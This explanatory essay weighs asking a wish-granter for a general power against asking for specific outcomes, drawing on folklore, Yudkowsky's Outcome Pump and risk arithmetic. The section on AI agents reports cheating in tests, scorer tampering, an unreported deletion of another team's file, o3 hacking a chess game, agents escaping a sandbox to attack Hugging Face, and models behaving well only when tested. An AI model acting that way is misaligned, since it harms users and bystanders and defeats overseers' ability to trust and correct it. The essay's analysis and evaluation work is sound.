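# Asking a wish-granter for a general power instead of a specific outcome

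## Wish-granters and how wishes go wrong

A wish-granter is an imaginary agent or device that brings about whatever a person asks of it. Folklore supplies genies, talismans and gods, and philosophers and computer scientists use them to study how people could safely instruct something far more powerful than themselves. The usual wish is an outcome request, in which the wisher names a state of the world, such as being rich, and the granter produces it. In cautionary stories the result is a misgrant, which fits the words of the request but not what the wisher wanted. One proposed remedy is a power request. The wisher asks once for a general ability to achieve their goals, whatever those turn out to be, and never deals with the granter again. Whether this is safer depends on why outcome requests fail.

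W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw* (1902) is a short version of the standard story. An old soldier brings a dried monkey's paw that grants three wishes to the home of Mr and Mrs White, who have one surviving child, a grown son named Herbert. Mr White, who can think of little he lacks, wishes for two hundred pounds to pay off the house. The next day a man from Herbert's employer tells the couple that Herbert has been killed by machinery at work. The firm admits no liability but offers them two hundred pounds in compensation. About a week after the burial, Mrs White makes her husband wish their son alive again, though the accident had left a body that his father could recognise only by its clothing. That night something begins knocking at the front door. Mr White finds the paw and makes his last wish, and the knocking stops. His first wish had brought him exactly the amount he named, but he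 had not thought to add that his son should stay alive.

### The Outcome Pump

Jacobs never explains how the paw works, so a reader can blame the disaster on a curse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, rules out that explanation in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) by imagining the Outcome Pump, a device with no mind or ill will. Its tiny time machine resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the user connects its sensors to a coin, specifies heads and flips, the coin comes up heads, because time resets after tails and people experience only the history without a reset. The pump cannot break the laws of physics, and it fails mechanically if the specified outcome is too improbable.

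The user can also supply a "future function" that gives each outcome its own probability of reset. If an outcome would otherwise have had probability *p*, and its reset probability is *r*, its final probability is proportional to *p* × (1 − *r*). For a fair coin with *r* at 99% for heads and 1% for tails, the weights are 0.5 × 0.01 and 0.5 × 0.99, so tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads. A user who wants as much of something as possible, but doesn't know how much is attainable, can make *r* fall as the amount rises.

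Suppose a fire has trapped the user's elderly mother in a building, and the user is in a wheelchair and cannot go in. The pump does not accept English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, has the software extend the match to her whole body, and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. When the user presses Enter, the gas main explodes, and the blast throws her shattered body away from the centre at great speed.

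The future function scored only distance, and an explosion would throw her a long way. Suppose a rescue by firefighters had one chance in ten and an explosion one in ten thousand. The explosion would still become the likelier result if the function favoured its greater distance by a factor of more than a thousand, and nothing in the function counted her death against it. Because a human rescuer would never consider an explosion, the user did not forbid one. Yudkowsky compares this to the mistake of biologists who thought only of solutions they would have used themselves. They expected selection for small populations to make animals limit their breeding, but when experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, it produced cannibalism.

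The user can patch the wish by assigning a near-certain reset to any future in which the building's materials scatter too widely, but the mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user can forbid that as well. Yudkowsky parodies this patching with a wish that defines "mother" and rules out exploding the building, crumbling the walls so that the building no longer has boundaries, and waiting for the fire to finish so that a rescue worker can carry out the corpse. Each clause records one judgement that the user would have made instantly on seeing the event. Because the number of possible events has no practical limit, the wish grows towards a table of the user's judgements on every course the world could take.

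The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, but the button is not a reliable substitute for the table. Every future function gives a near-certain reset to futures in which the user presses it, so the pump should avoid anything that would upset the user enough to do so. But the score depends only on whether the button is pressed, so a future in which the user is horrified but cannot reach it scores as well as one in which the user is content. In the essay, a burning beam drops from the sky and crushes the user as they reach for the button. One commenter suggested that time should reset by default unless a satisfied user enters a long password. The commenter admitted that the pump might then produce a user whose brain had spontaneously rewired itself to hate the mother, but thought a proper rescue far more probable.

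The parable is most open to attack on probability. Another commenter, Thomas, pointed out that people get rescued from burning buildings much more often than buildings explode and hurl people out. Thomas argued that the pump would probably save the mother if it never reset when she was more than 100 metres away twenty minutes from now, and otherwise reset 99.9% of the time. Demanding the same distance within five seconds, with a 99.9999% chance of a reset for failure, might well blow up the building, because no ordinary rescue is that fast. On this view, only wishes for very improbable things are unsafe. A third commenter replied that the pump draws on the probabilities of physics, which need not match anyone's sense of what normally happens at a fire. Thomas seems right about mild requests, but nobody needs a wish-granter for outcomes that were already likely.

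A safe request would have to specify that the mother ends up alive, unburned and preferably not traumatised. It would also have to rule out rescues that kill another person, though perhaps not those that kill the family dog. Yudkowsky also asks how to weigh the life of a convicted murderer and the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue. All these judgements together have a finite Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a shortest complete description of them exists, but that description could still be long. In a later comment he puts it somewhere between a hundred and a billion bits and uses 13,333 as a stand-in. He concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because the user cannot tell in advance which of these values a particular route to the goal will affect.

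He therefore distinguishes three kinds of genie. Some are safe, and the wisher need only ask them to "do what I should wish for". Others, including the Outcome Pump, are dangerous whatever the wisher asks. The rest have little power or little intelligence. Wishing is unnecessary with a safe genie, because it would act on the wisher's values without being asked.

One commenter complained that the division is too sharp and expected a continuum of genies with different mixtures of safety and usefulness. Another suggested that a good genie could be imperfect, because the choices it finds hard tend to be ones where a mistake matters little to the wisher. Suppose it must choose between a lifespan of 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and one of 201 years with a 21% chance. It may choose wrongly, but the wisher will hardly mind. Turning the wisher into a long-lived fungal colony would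 matter enormously, but the genie could easily work out the wisher's preference in that case.

### Literal, hostile and faithful granters

Yudkowsky sorts genies by whether it is safe to make a wish to them. For testing a new kind of request, it helps to sort them by how they treat what the wisher left unstated. A literal granter ignores it. A hostile granter looks for harmful ways to read the wish. A faithful granter shares the wisher's standards of judgement and fills the gaps as the wisher would. The Outcome Pump is literal. The monkey's paw is better classed as hostile, because the holy man who enchanted it wanted to show that people who interfere with fate do so to their sorrow. Someone whose wish led to a death could not tell from the result alone whether the granter was literal or hostile.

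*Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), by the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, names two ways that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, can go wrong as literal wish-granters. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his touch, misreads the request. For example, it changes the user's phone number when asked to deal with spam calls. A "golem" genie achieves the right result but causes harm in the process, for instance by hacking an airline to book a seat on a full flight. In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), Schneier adds the example of a coding agent that edits the tests when told to make software pass them.

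Schneier and Raghavan argue that more careful wording will not close the gap between what people say and what they mean, because speakers always leave most of their meaning unsaid. They borrow an example from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told there is, in the cells of the eggplant. People manage with incomplete requests because a reasonable listener knows what a reasonable speaker would want, or knows when to ask.

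A hostile granter uses that same skill against the speaker. *Genies, lawyers, and smart-asses* (2024), a commentary in a published debate on "proxy failure", is about this problem. Proxy failure happens when someone who wants one thing rewards a measurable stand-in for it, and others pursue the stand-in. The standard example comes from Hanoi, where the authorities wanted dead rats and asked for rat tails. The commentary opens with a shopper who frees a genie from a lamp and asks to be rich. The shopper at once adds conditions: no killing the shopper's parents for the inheritance, no killing anyone, no stolen money, no turning things to gold, no making everybody else poor. The list keeps growing until the shopper puts the lamp down and withdraws the wish.

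The commentators think the shopper's difficulty comes from a listener determined to misunderstand, not from a measurable target that is a poor stand-in for the real goal. In their example, a parent tells a child watching videos that it is time to put the tablet down, and the child lays it on the table and keeps watching. The parent spoke clearly and the child understood, but the child chose the other reading. With such a listener, "Every caveat is an opportunity for another loophole", because the words in each new condition also have more than one reading.

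They recommend appealing to shared understanding instead, as when a parent asks "can you do your homework?" and adds "you know what I mean". That can work on a child, who needs the excuse of having misunderstood, but not on a genie that answers to nobody and so needs no excuse. The commentators themselves say the appeal would be useless with a machine that merely optimises a given formula, which describes the Outcome Pump well.

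How much the choice of request matters depends on the granter. With a literal granter it can matter a great deal, since some requests leave less unstated than others, or leave out details whose omission does less damage. A hostile granter will defeat any request that has a harmful reading, and this applies to requests for a power too. Almost any request is safe with a faithful granter, so if asking for a power works only with that kind, the wisher could just as well ask for a specific outcome, such as money.

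### Knowing and caring

A commenter called Jiro offered a quick way to dismiss all of this under Yudkowsky's essay. Jiro argued that a genie in a story may be clueless, but a superintelligent AI cannot be. If it is clever enough to be dangerous, it knows that "make paperclips" means "make paperclips without killing anyone", and its makers need only program it to make paperclips in the way they mean. They could also question it about its plans before letting it act.

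Knowing what someone wants and caring about it are separate properties. Other commenters told Jiro that the words "do what I mean" will affect what a machine does only if somebody has already built it to act on what people mean. Otherwise, the words just give the machine one more fact about what its user would like. A programmer can name a procedure "do what you mean" and still have written one that does something else. The machine's intelligence does not fix the mistake, because the machine uses it to pursue the aims it already has.

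In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the essay, objecting that people were citing it as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the essay, whose central example is not an AI, is about the complexity of human values and therefore how much information has to enter a system's preferences before its power is safe to use. He says he always expected that a superintelligence would easily get the same information into its beliefs.

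A hostile granter shows most plainly that understanding a wish is separate from granting it as intended, since it must know what the wisher meant in order to thwart it. According to *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), exploiting a loophole requires representing one's own goals, inferring the other party's, recognising that they conflict, and spotting the ambiguity in the instruction. The researchers first gave language models, the systems behind chatbots, instructions that competed with what a user wanted. The models then selectively misread the user's ambiguous requests in favour of those earlier instructions. In this setting, a better grasp of the user's purpose helped a model get round it.

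The dispute continued because language models had begun to do much of what people asked. A commenter named cubefox argued that the models both understand instructions and carry them out as intended, without sharing a whole human morality. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett agreed, and further argued that if a model can reliably rate how good a situation is, the complexity of human values is no longer much of an obstacle, since designers can have another system aim for high ratings. Yudkowsky replied that a rating has to exist somewhere physically, perhaps as a person pressing a button, and that a capable enough machine could raise its score by drugging the person or seizing the button. Barnett expected supervisors to keep control, partly because checking work is easier than doing it.

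In a comment on the same essay, the writer Gwern offered cubefox a small counterexample. Every week for about a year, he had asked ChatGPT for a poem that did not rhyme, and it had kept producing rhymes, even though it could explain what rhyme was in a separate session. An older model without the later training in following instructions did not have this problem. The failure was harmless and became less frequent during 2024, but it shows a system failing to act on relevant knowledge it had, for reasons its makers had not intended.

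Cubefox and Barnett are more convincing about everyday requests, which machines can grant without a whole morality. They have not shown that a granter would stay obedient if it were powerful enough to take control of whatever its makers use to judge it. One commenter found it hopeful that machines came to understand human wishes before they became powerful enough to be lethal, because their makers can now train them to do what people mean. The same commenter warned that a machine that only pretends to care could also pass that training.

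## The argument for asking for a power

A wisher usually cannot find out in advance whether a granter is literal, hostile or faithful, but can still decide what to ask for and how often to ask. The argument for a power request relies on both choices. It has five premises:

1. Every dealing with a granter carries some risk of a misgrant.
2. A wisher who asks for outcomes will need many dealings, because people have many goals and keep acquiring new ones.
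3. A power request takes only one dealing.
4. The holder of the power then chooses the means, sees the results and can correct mistakes.
5. The wisher does not have to state goals that they do not yet know they will have.

The conclusion is that someone who would otherwise ask for many outcomes does better to ask once for a general power and then leave the granter alone.

The holder's freedom to choose the means matters most when the granter is literal. The Outcome Pump blew up the burning building because nothing in the request counted against it. Suppose the user in the wheelchair already had a general power and used it to enter the fire unharmed. They would look for the mother, pick a staircase that was still standing and change course if the floor began to give way. They would apply their own values at every step, including values they could not have put into words.

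Yudkowsky claims that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality. Someone who wishes for a power already has a morality to guide how they use it, so nobody needs to write one down for the granter. But this addresses only what the wisher does with the power. The granter still has to decide exactly what "general power" means, and can get that wrong as with any other wish.

Someone who holds a power can correct mistakes by working in steps. The Outcome Pump delivers a finished result, whereas the holder of a power can raise a fallen beam slightly, see whether the wall holds, and lower the beam if it doesn't. This helps only if the damage shows while it is still small. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay knew some young merchants who used federal money to revive their shopping district with better lighting, landscaping and a fountain. They chose the means themselves and could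 watch the improvements arrive over several years, but then their landlords raised the rents and the merchants had to move out.

A wisher also cannot specify outcomes for goals they do not yet have. Yudkowsky's essay opens with a wish for immortality from the Open-Source Wish Project, an attempt to write wishes without loopholes. The wish specifies how fast the wisher's body must heal and limits disabling illness to ten days in a row or fifteen days in a year. But its only provision for where the wisher will live is "in the locations of my choice". The drafters could not know where someone would want to live centuries later, so on that point they asked for a power instead of an outcome.

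Another commenter argued that much of what a person means by a wish does not exist until somebody asks them about a particular case, and that their answers can depend on the order of the questions. If so, even a faithful granter could not learn all of the wisher's future preferences by reading their mind now. A wisher who holds a general power can instead decide each case when it comes up.

### Earlier versions

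The argument seems to have no standard statement. People mostly make it on forums and in stories, and usually give only one or two of its premises. *Avoiding a monkey's-paw-type wishing scenario*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, asked whether logic, economics, game theory, theology or philosophy had a name for the problem of making a safe request to a powerful being with unknown motives. The replies were mostly stories, jokes and advice.

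In *My 3 Wishes*, an undated thread on Physics Forums, munky99999 comes closest to making the full argument. The poster had been watching an episode of *The X-Files* in which the investigator Mulder wishes for peace on earth and the genie removes everybody else from the planet. So munky99999 planned to ask for immortality, omnipotence and free will, or the nearest thing to omnipotence the genie could manage. When someone recommended chocolates and a cruise instead, the poster replied that an immortal and omnipotent person would have unlimited amounts of those. Another member called the wish for immortality a waste, since an omnipotent person could make themselves immortal. The poster kept it in case the power fell short of omnipotence.

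Others noticed that one large request could replace the rest. In *What if you had a genie* (2012), a thread on a programming forum, a member observes that each wish invites a bigger one until the wisher is asking for "omni-things", and wonders what the third wish would then be for. In *The genie game*, on a science forum, one player asks for the power to make any spoken wish come true but still lists riches and mind control as separate wishes, though that power would provide both.

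Part of the appeal comes from a rule in many genie stories that forbids wishing for more wishes. A general power gives the wisher as much as unlimited wishes would without technically breaking the rule. The wisher can also use it without returning to a granter, which extra wishes would require. In a short story by Ted Prodromou in the magazine Strange Horizons, the narrator considers asking a genie for knowledge of every other lamp, magic carp and shooting star he could use. The genie estimates that this would bring him fourteen more wishes, perhaps seventeen. He would have to deal with a granter for each one.

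In stories and games, asking for the power tends to end badly. In *Let's Play "Twist My Wish!"* (2007), the earliest of these threads with a known date, a member recalls turning a player who wished to become a deity into Larry, a demigod of impotence. TV Tropes, a fan encyclopedia of plot devices, describes a story in which a girl named Gaz has wasted two wishes and may not ask for more. She wishes for the ability to grant her own, and she and the genie swap lives. The poster on Physics Forums had foreseen this trick and wanted the wish for free will to avoid becoming a genie who could act only for other people.

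Reedsy's *The Lamp Comes With a Manual* gives reasons for preferring one's own means to magic. In the story, a genie hands a woman named Keisha worksheets for her finances and apartment search. He explains that people lose what they get by magic, or get it with an ironic twist, while the wishes they grant themselves last. Keisha objects that this is just work. By teaching her an ordinary power, the genie avoids the risk of granting a magical one wrongly.

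### The Fisherman and His Wife

In the Brothers Grimm's tale *The Fisherman and His Wife*, a wisher keeps coming back for more. According to the summary on *Benevolent Genie*, a page on the fan wiki Tropedia, a grateful fish offers a fisherman unlimited wishes. He consults his wife, who wants something greater each time the fish grants a wish. Finally she wants to be like God, and the couple end up destitute again. Tropedia interprets this ending as a clever way of granting the wish, because God doesn't need titles or possessions. In milder retellings, she asks to be queen of the universe, and the angry fish takes back all its gifts.

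The tale supports the claim that asking for specific outcomes leads to more requests. Nothing satisfied the wife for long, so there was always another request. The last one went badly, and the couple lost everything they had gained from the earlier ones.

The rest of the tale fits the argument poorly. The fish had granted the wife's earlier requests without a twist, and the request that ruined her was the closest to asking for a power. Tropedia's interpretation is that the fish gave her God's lack of needs but not God's abilities. If the fish was instead angry at the size of the request, making it first would not have helped her. Under either interpretation, she would have done best to stop before making that request.

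### The arithmetic of repeated dealings

Let *p* be the chance that one outcome request ends in disaster, meaning serious harm that nobody can undo. The chance of getting through that request safely is 1 − *p*. If the risk stays the same and no request affects another, the chance of getting through *N* requests is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore:

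1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A wisher who makes one request a year for fifty years, with a 2% risk each time, has a 64% chance of at least one disaster.

A power request has two sources of risk. Let *q* be the chance that granting the power ends in disaster, *r* the chance that the holder causes a disaster on any one use, and *M* the number of uses. The total risk is:

1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)^*M*

*M* will normally be larger than *N*, because a holder who works in steps uses the power several times for each goal. Two hundred uses would allow four for each of the fifty goals.

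| Approach | Risk when granted | Risk per request or use | Number | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome requests | none | 2% | 50 | 64% |
| Power, careless holder | 20% | 0.5% | 200 | 71% |
| Power, careful holder | 20% | 0.05% | 200 | 28% |

The careless holder gains nothing, because four uses at 0.5% carry almost the same risk as one request at 2%. The two hundred uses are therefore about as dangerous as the fifty requests, and the granting carries an additional 20% risk. With the other figures unchanged, the power request is safer only if *r* is below about 0.39%.

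Whether *r* can be that low depends on how well the holder corrects mistakes. If the holder makes a serious mistake in 5% of uses and corrects 90% of those mistakes before the harm becomes permanent, *r* is 0.5%. If they correct 99%, *r* is 0.05%. This difference accounts for the whole gap between 71% and 28%, so dealing with the wish-granter only once is no advantage unless the holder corrects mistakes well afterwards.

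The argument also depends on how many requests the power replaces. Even a holder who never makes a mistake faces the 20% risk when the power is granted, and at 2% each, it takes twelve outcome requests to exceed that. Three wishes, the traditional allowance, carry a combined risk of only 5.9%. Someone who only wants to get their mother out of a fire makes one request either way, so asking for a power is worthwhile only if they would choose the means better than the granter would.

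The stories may also make *p* look higher than it is. *Chaining the evil genie*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about AI safety, argues that people tend to stop after finding a few loopholes in a proposed goal for a powerful machine, although this does not prove that a safe goal is impossible or even difficult to write. If careful drafting could reduce *p* to 0.01%, fifty outcome requests would carry a total risk of about 0.5%, and few power requests could be as safe. Still, anyone who could draft outcome requests that well could probably draft a safer power request too, lowering *q* as well.

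Finally, the formulas leave out how much harm each disaster does. Fifty requests, each with a 2% risk of disaster, produce one disaster on average. If a misgranted general power did ten times as much harm as a misgranted outcome, a 20% risk of it would carry twice the expected harm of all fifty requests, even before the holder used the power. The narrator of Prodromou's story reaches a similar view when his bargaining turns dangerous and he wishes he had just taken a red Bugatti.

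### When the risks are not independent

The figure of 64% is correct only if each request fails independently of the others. But the same granter answers all of them, so whatever spoils one request is likely to affect the next. In one hypothetical world, every granter means well but spoils one request in fifty at random. In another, one granter in fifty is hostile and ruins every request, while the rest never fail. In both worlds, a first request to an unknown granter has a 2% chance of disaster.

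After fifty requests, the total risk is 64% in the world of fallible granters. In the world with a few hostile granters it is still 2%, because a hostile granter would ruin the first request, and one that granted it safely would grant the rest safely too. A wisher in that world gains nothing by making fewer requests, and a power request with a 20% risk would be ten times as dangerous as all fifty outcome requests. In general, if each request carries a 2% risk, the total risk over fifty requests can be anywhere from 2% to 100%, depending on how the failures are correlated.

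If the wisher knows that the granter is hostile, the only safe choice is not to deal with it at all. A member of the Straight Dope thread argues from expected value that if the granter will make sure every wish leaves the wisher worse off, the wisher is better off not making one. In Prodromou's story, the narrator's first wish obliges the genie to answer his questions honestly. The genie then admits that he would twist even a bargain they had both agreed to, and says he has already found six loopholes in that first wish.

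Choosing one's own means may not help much either. Another member of the thread had written a story about a sorcerer who asked a captive demon only for information, which had to be accurate, and then decided whether and how to act on it. The sorcerer thought this arrangement was perfect, but the demon still found a way to take revenge. A hostile source can do a good deal of harm by choosing which true statements to make.

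Repeated dealings can make a wisher safer if hostile granters also spoil small requests. Suppose one granter in five is hostile, and that hostile granters spoil half of all trivial requests while the others spoil none. If a granter handles five trivial requests properly, the chance that it is hostile falls from 20% to less than 1%. A wisher who starts by asking for a general power has no such evidence. The test fails, though, if a hostile granter behaves well until the stakes are high.

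The risk can also grow from one request to the next. The couple with the monkey's paw made their second wish only because of what the first had done, and the fisherman's wife asked for something larger each time. When later requests are the dangerous ones, a wisher can avoid most of the risk by making a few modest requests and stopping. The case for asking once for a general power is therefore strongest when the granter is well-meaning but error-prone and the wisher has a long series of goals.

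### Evidence from AI agents

Nobody can measure *p* for a genie, but AI agents now carry out many requests, and researchers have begun to count how often they do so in ways the user would reject. In July 2026, Schneier and Raghavan, who described the "Dionysus" and "golem" failures, proposed measuring both with a "genie coefficient", a pun on the Gini coefficient of income inequality. It would measure the gap between what a user asked an AI system to do, as a reasonable person would understand the request, and what the system did.

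Each test would include a tempting wrong approach, such as a literal misreading or an unauthorised shortcut, and some tasks would have no honest solution. The agent would use real tools in a sealed-off copy of a real system. Testers would vary the software around the model, which controls how freely it can act. They would score the agent on its worst behaviour, weighting each failure by the harm it would cause outside the test. They would also have to check that the agent did the work, since otherwise an agent that refused every task or asked endless questions could get a perfect score. The coefficient is still a proposal, with no measured values.

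The nearest published figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan. One of its tests measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, the user wanted more space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

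If these rates were used as *p* in the formula, GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 33% chance of at least one disaster in fifty requests, and Gemini 3.8 Flash a 99% chance in five. But cheating on a test scenario is not a disaster, and often it does no harm. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which only a game of chess was at stake. The research group Palisade told OpenAI's model o3 to win against a chess program it could not beat, and the model hacked the game's files or software in 88% of runs.

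Reports from everyday use suggest that most misbehaviour by agents does limited damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. An AI model rated 40.7% of them as negligible, 38.1% as minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning that the harm was irreversible or critical. Multiplying that last figure by a model's cheating rate would not give a reliable disaster rate, because nobody has verified the reports, people are more likely to post about dramatic failures, and the collection doesn't count the times when nothing went wrong.

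Cheating rates also change with the wording of the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on a set of cybersecurity problems and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts, although an audit by the US standards agency NIST had found it in only 0.3% of logs from the same set. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure cut the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four of the models cheat more. With these warnings, fewer models looked up answers on the web, and more probed the testing system. Similarly, when Yudkowsky's user banned explosions, the result was a fall from a window.

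Cheating can become more dangerous over time even if its rate stays constant. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that more capable models may find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more harm. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its AI monitor for cheating may miss some cases.

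Harmless cheating can still be a warning about how a model will behave when more is at stake. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the same concern. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Faisal also cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Both cases suggest that a model's cheating rate is better evidence of what kind of granter the model is than of how risky any single request is.

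The differences between models matter more to the argument than any single rate. If tasks were independent, a user could give GPT-6.2 Astra about 120 of them before the chance of any cheating equalled the chance of cheating on one task given to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A user who could choose between granters would therefore reduce the risk of cheating more by picking the better model than by cutting fifty requests to one. However, the averages don't show that the tasks are independent. A model that cheated every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, and its user could repeat the safe kinds of task without adding any risk.

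Even a low score is only as reliable as the test that produced it. A commenter on Schneier and Raghavan's essay noted that AI systems can, or soon will, detect when someone is testing them. A model that behaved well only during tests would get the same score as one that always behaved well, just as a patient, hostile granter would pass a test made up of trivial requests.

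## How a granted power can misfire, when it is given and when it is used

A request for a power can go wrong when the power is granted and again when it is used, as King Midas's did. The granter first has to decide what the wisher's words mean, and a bad reading may create a power nobody would want. When the holder later uses the power, something has to work out how to produce the result they want, and what it produces may be another misgrant.

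### King Midas

In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, translated by Brookes More (1922), King Midas asks for the power to make gold rather than for gold itself. He had entertained old Silenus for ten days and then taken him home to Bacchus (the Roman Dionysus), who was Silenus's foster-son. Bacchus lets Midas choose his reward, and Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold. The god agrees, though he is sorry that Midas has chosen something harmful.

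Midas then tries the power on small things, as a careful holder should. He touches a twig, a stone, a clod of earth, some ears of wheat and an apple, and all of them turn to gold. He is delighted until his servants bring dinner. The bread hardens in his hand, the meat turns to gold between his teeth, and the wine becomes liquid gold in his mouth. Starving and thirsty, he begs Bacchus to take the gift back. Bacchus cancels the gift and sends him to wash off the last of it at the source of a river near Sardis.

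Midas should have seen the danger when the apple turned to gold, since it was food, but he noticed only that the power worked. He also never checked whether he could touch something without changing it. His request is broader in Ovid's Latin (*Metamorphoses* 11.100–128) than the translation suggests. The phrase *quicquid corpore contigero* means "whatever I touch with my body", which includes his teeth and throat as well as his hands.

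A person can normally choose not to use an ability. Someone who can swim, for example, can stay on the bank. Midas received a permanent effect, which he could control only by choosing what his body touched. The wording of his wish could describe either an ability or a permanent effect, and he had not thought to say which he meant.

A general power can have the same defect as Midas's narrow one, even though it could have let him turn the bread back. In *The Perfect Meta Wish*, a fable posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ian asks a genie for everything he wishes, whenever he wishes it. Five years later he has barely moved, and he tells his twin brother how hard it is to refrain when every wish comes true. Because he had asked for things "whenever I wish", he had no time to reconsider between wanting something and getting it.

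Schneier and Raghavan mention Midas alongside other legends in which the wisher left out something that seemed too obvious to say. Tithonus receives immortality without lasting youth and withers away. The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fill a cistern, and it keeps carrying water until the house floods.

Midas survived only because Bacchus agreed to help him a second time. Asking for a power is supposed to remove the need to go back to the granter, and a device like the Outcome Pump would have no pity to appeal to. A wisher who cannot count on a second request therefore has to include in the first one a way to stop the power and a way to give it up.

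### What the granter has to interpret

If the wisher says, "Make me able to achieve my goals," the wish-granter can interpret any of the terms "me", "my goals" and "able" in a way that satisfies the request without giving the wisher any real power.

Suppose someone wishes for the power to achieve "my goals." Let *G* be the set of things the wisher wants to bring about and *A* the set of things they can bring about. The wish is fulfilled in any world where *G* ⊆ *A*, meaning that everything in *G* is also in *A*. The wisher expects the granter to enlarge *A*, but shrinking *G* also works and can take less effort. If the wisher wants nothing at all, *G* is empty and the condition holds automatically.

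Political philosophers met the same problem when they tried to define freedom. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin originally described political liberty as the area within which a person can do what they want. He later corrected this definition, in a passage quoted in an essay from the Mises Institute. If freedom depended on satisfying desires, he wrote, he could increase his freedom just as effectively by eliminating his desires, and could make other people free by conditioning them to want less.

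The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* gives the example of a perfectly contented slave, who can satisfy every desire they have but is still a slave. It also quotes Berlin's comparison with a wounded leg, where a person can stop the pain by healing the wound or by cutting off the leg.

The user in the wheelchair wants to rescue their mother from the burning building but cannot. A granter could fulfill the request by removing the user's love for her, so that they no longer want to rescue her.

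A literal granter may well prefer removing the wisher's wants to granting the power. The Outcome Pump tends to produce whichever acceptable future was most likely to begin with. Suppose the wisher has a one-in-a-million chance of soon suffering a brain injury that leaves them wanting nothing, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of gaining a general power by accident. If the pump counts both futures as successes, the injury is a million times more likely than the power. Even Thomas, who defended the pump, thought it dangerous for very improbable wishes, and a general power is about as improbable as a wish can be.

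According to the encyclopedia, philosophers who define liberty as the absence of obstacles now tend to say that a person is free if nothing prevents them from doing "whatever one might desire to do". Asking for the power to do whatever one might want is one way to repair the wish, because the granter can't fulfill it just by removing the wisher's actual desires. The contented slave is unfree by this definition because they couldn't leave if they wanted to.

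The repair works only if the granter knows which wants "might" covers. If it covers only what this person could come to want, the granter can alter their mind so that they could never want much. If it covers every conceivable want, it includes contradictory ones, which no power could satisfy. The wisher has to specify a range between the two.

Listing the wisher's current goals would prevent this trick, but the power would then not serve goals the wisher acquires later.

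The philosopher John Christman offers a more promising approach, also described in the encyclopedia. He judges whether people are free in their desires by how those desires arose, whatever their content. A desire counts as someone's own if they reached it by weighing other options, but not if it came from manipulation. A wisher could borrow this test and ask for the power to achieve whatever goals they form by their own reflection, without tampering by the granter. The granter would still have to decide what counts as tampering, because any great power changes what its holder wants. For example, someone who can suddenly travel anywhere will start wanting to see places they had never thought about.

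A complete ban on changing desires would not suit everyone either. The encyclopedia describes a smoker who longs to be rid of her craving while she drives to the tobacconist's, a detour that will probably make her miss an important train. Stoics and Buddhist sages have treated the loss of desires as an achievement. The wisher can allow for such cases by forbidding the granter to change the wisher's desires but staying free to change them later.

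In the fable, Ian's brother Augustin asks the genie for "the right wishes" and gets them. When the twins meet again, Augustin looks far healthier than Ian, but he envies him one thing, the freedom to change his wishes. Augustin gave up that freedom when he let the genie decide which wishes were right.

The word "me" also needs interpreting. The easiest way to make someone able to walk into a fire may be to replace them with something that does not burn, and the request leaves open whether that thing would still be the wisher. To settle this, the draft wish for immortality that Yudkowsky quotes specifies a version of "my current body containing my current mental state". Read literally, this would freeze the wisher's mind, so they could never learn anything or change an opinion. Without the word "current", the granter could put almost any mind into the body. The drafters needed a rule for which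 changes a person survives, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

"Able" has a weak sense that can be satisfied without changing the wisher. A burglar facing a combination lock is able to open it in this sense, because some sequence of turns would work and nothing stops them from making it. But they do not know the sequence, so they are unable to open it in the sense that matters to them. A granter could use the weak sense to argue that the wisher already has the power they asked for. For example, the user outside the burning building may already be able to get help in this sense, because there may be a sentence they could shout that would persuade a passer-by to run in.

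The wisher therefore has to ask to know how to achieve their goals, and to be able to do it in time and without unacceptable sacrifices. Which sacrifices are acceptable depends on many of the values that asking for a power was supposed to let the wisher leave unstated. If the wisher could save their mother only by going blind, the granter would have to know whether that counts as being able to save her.

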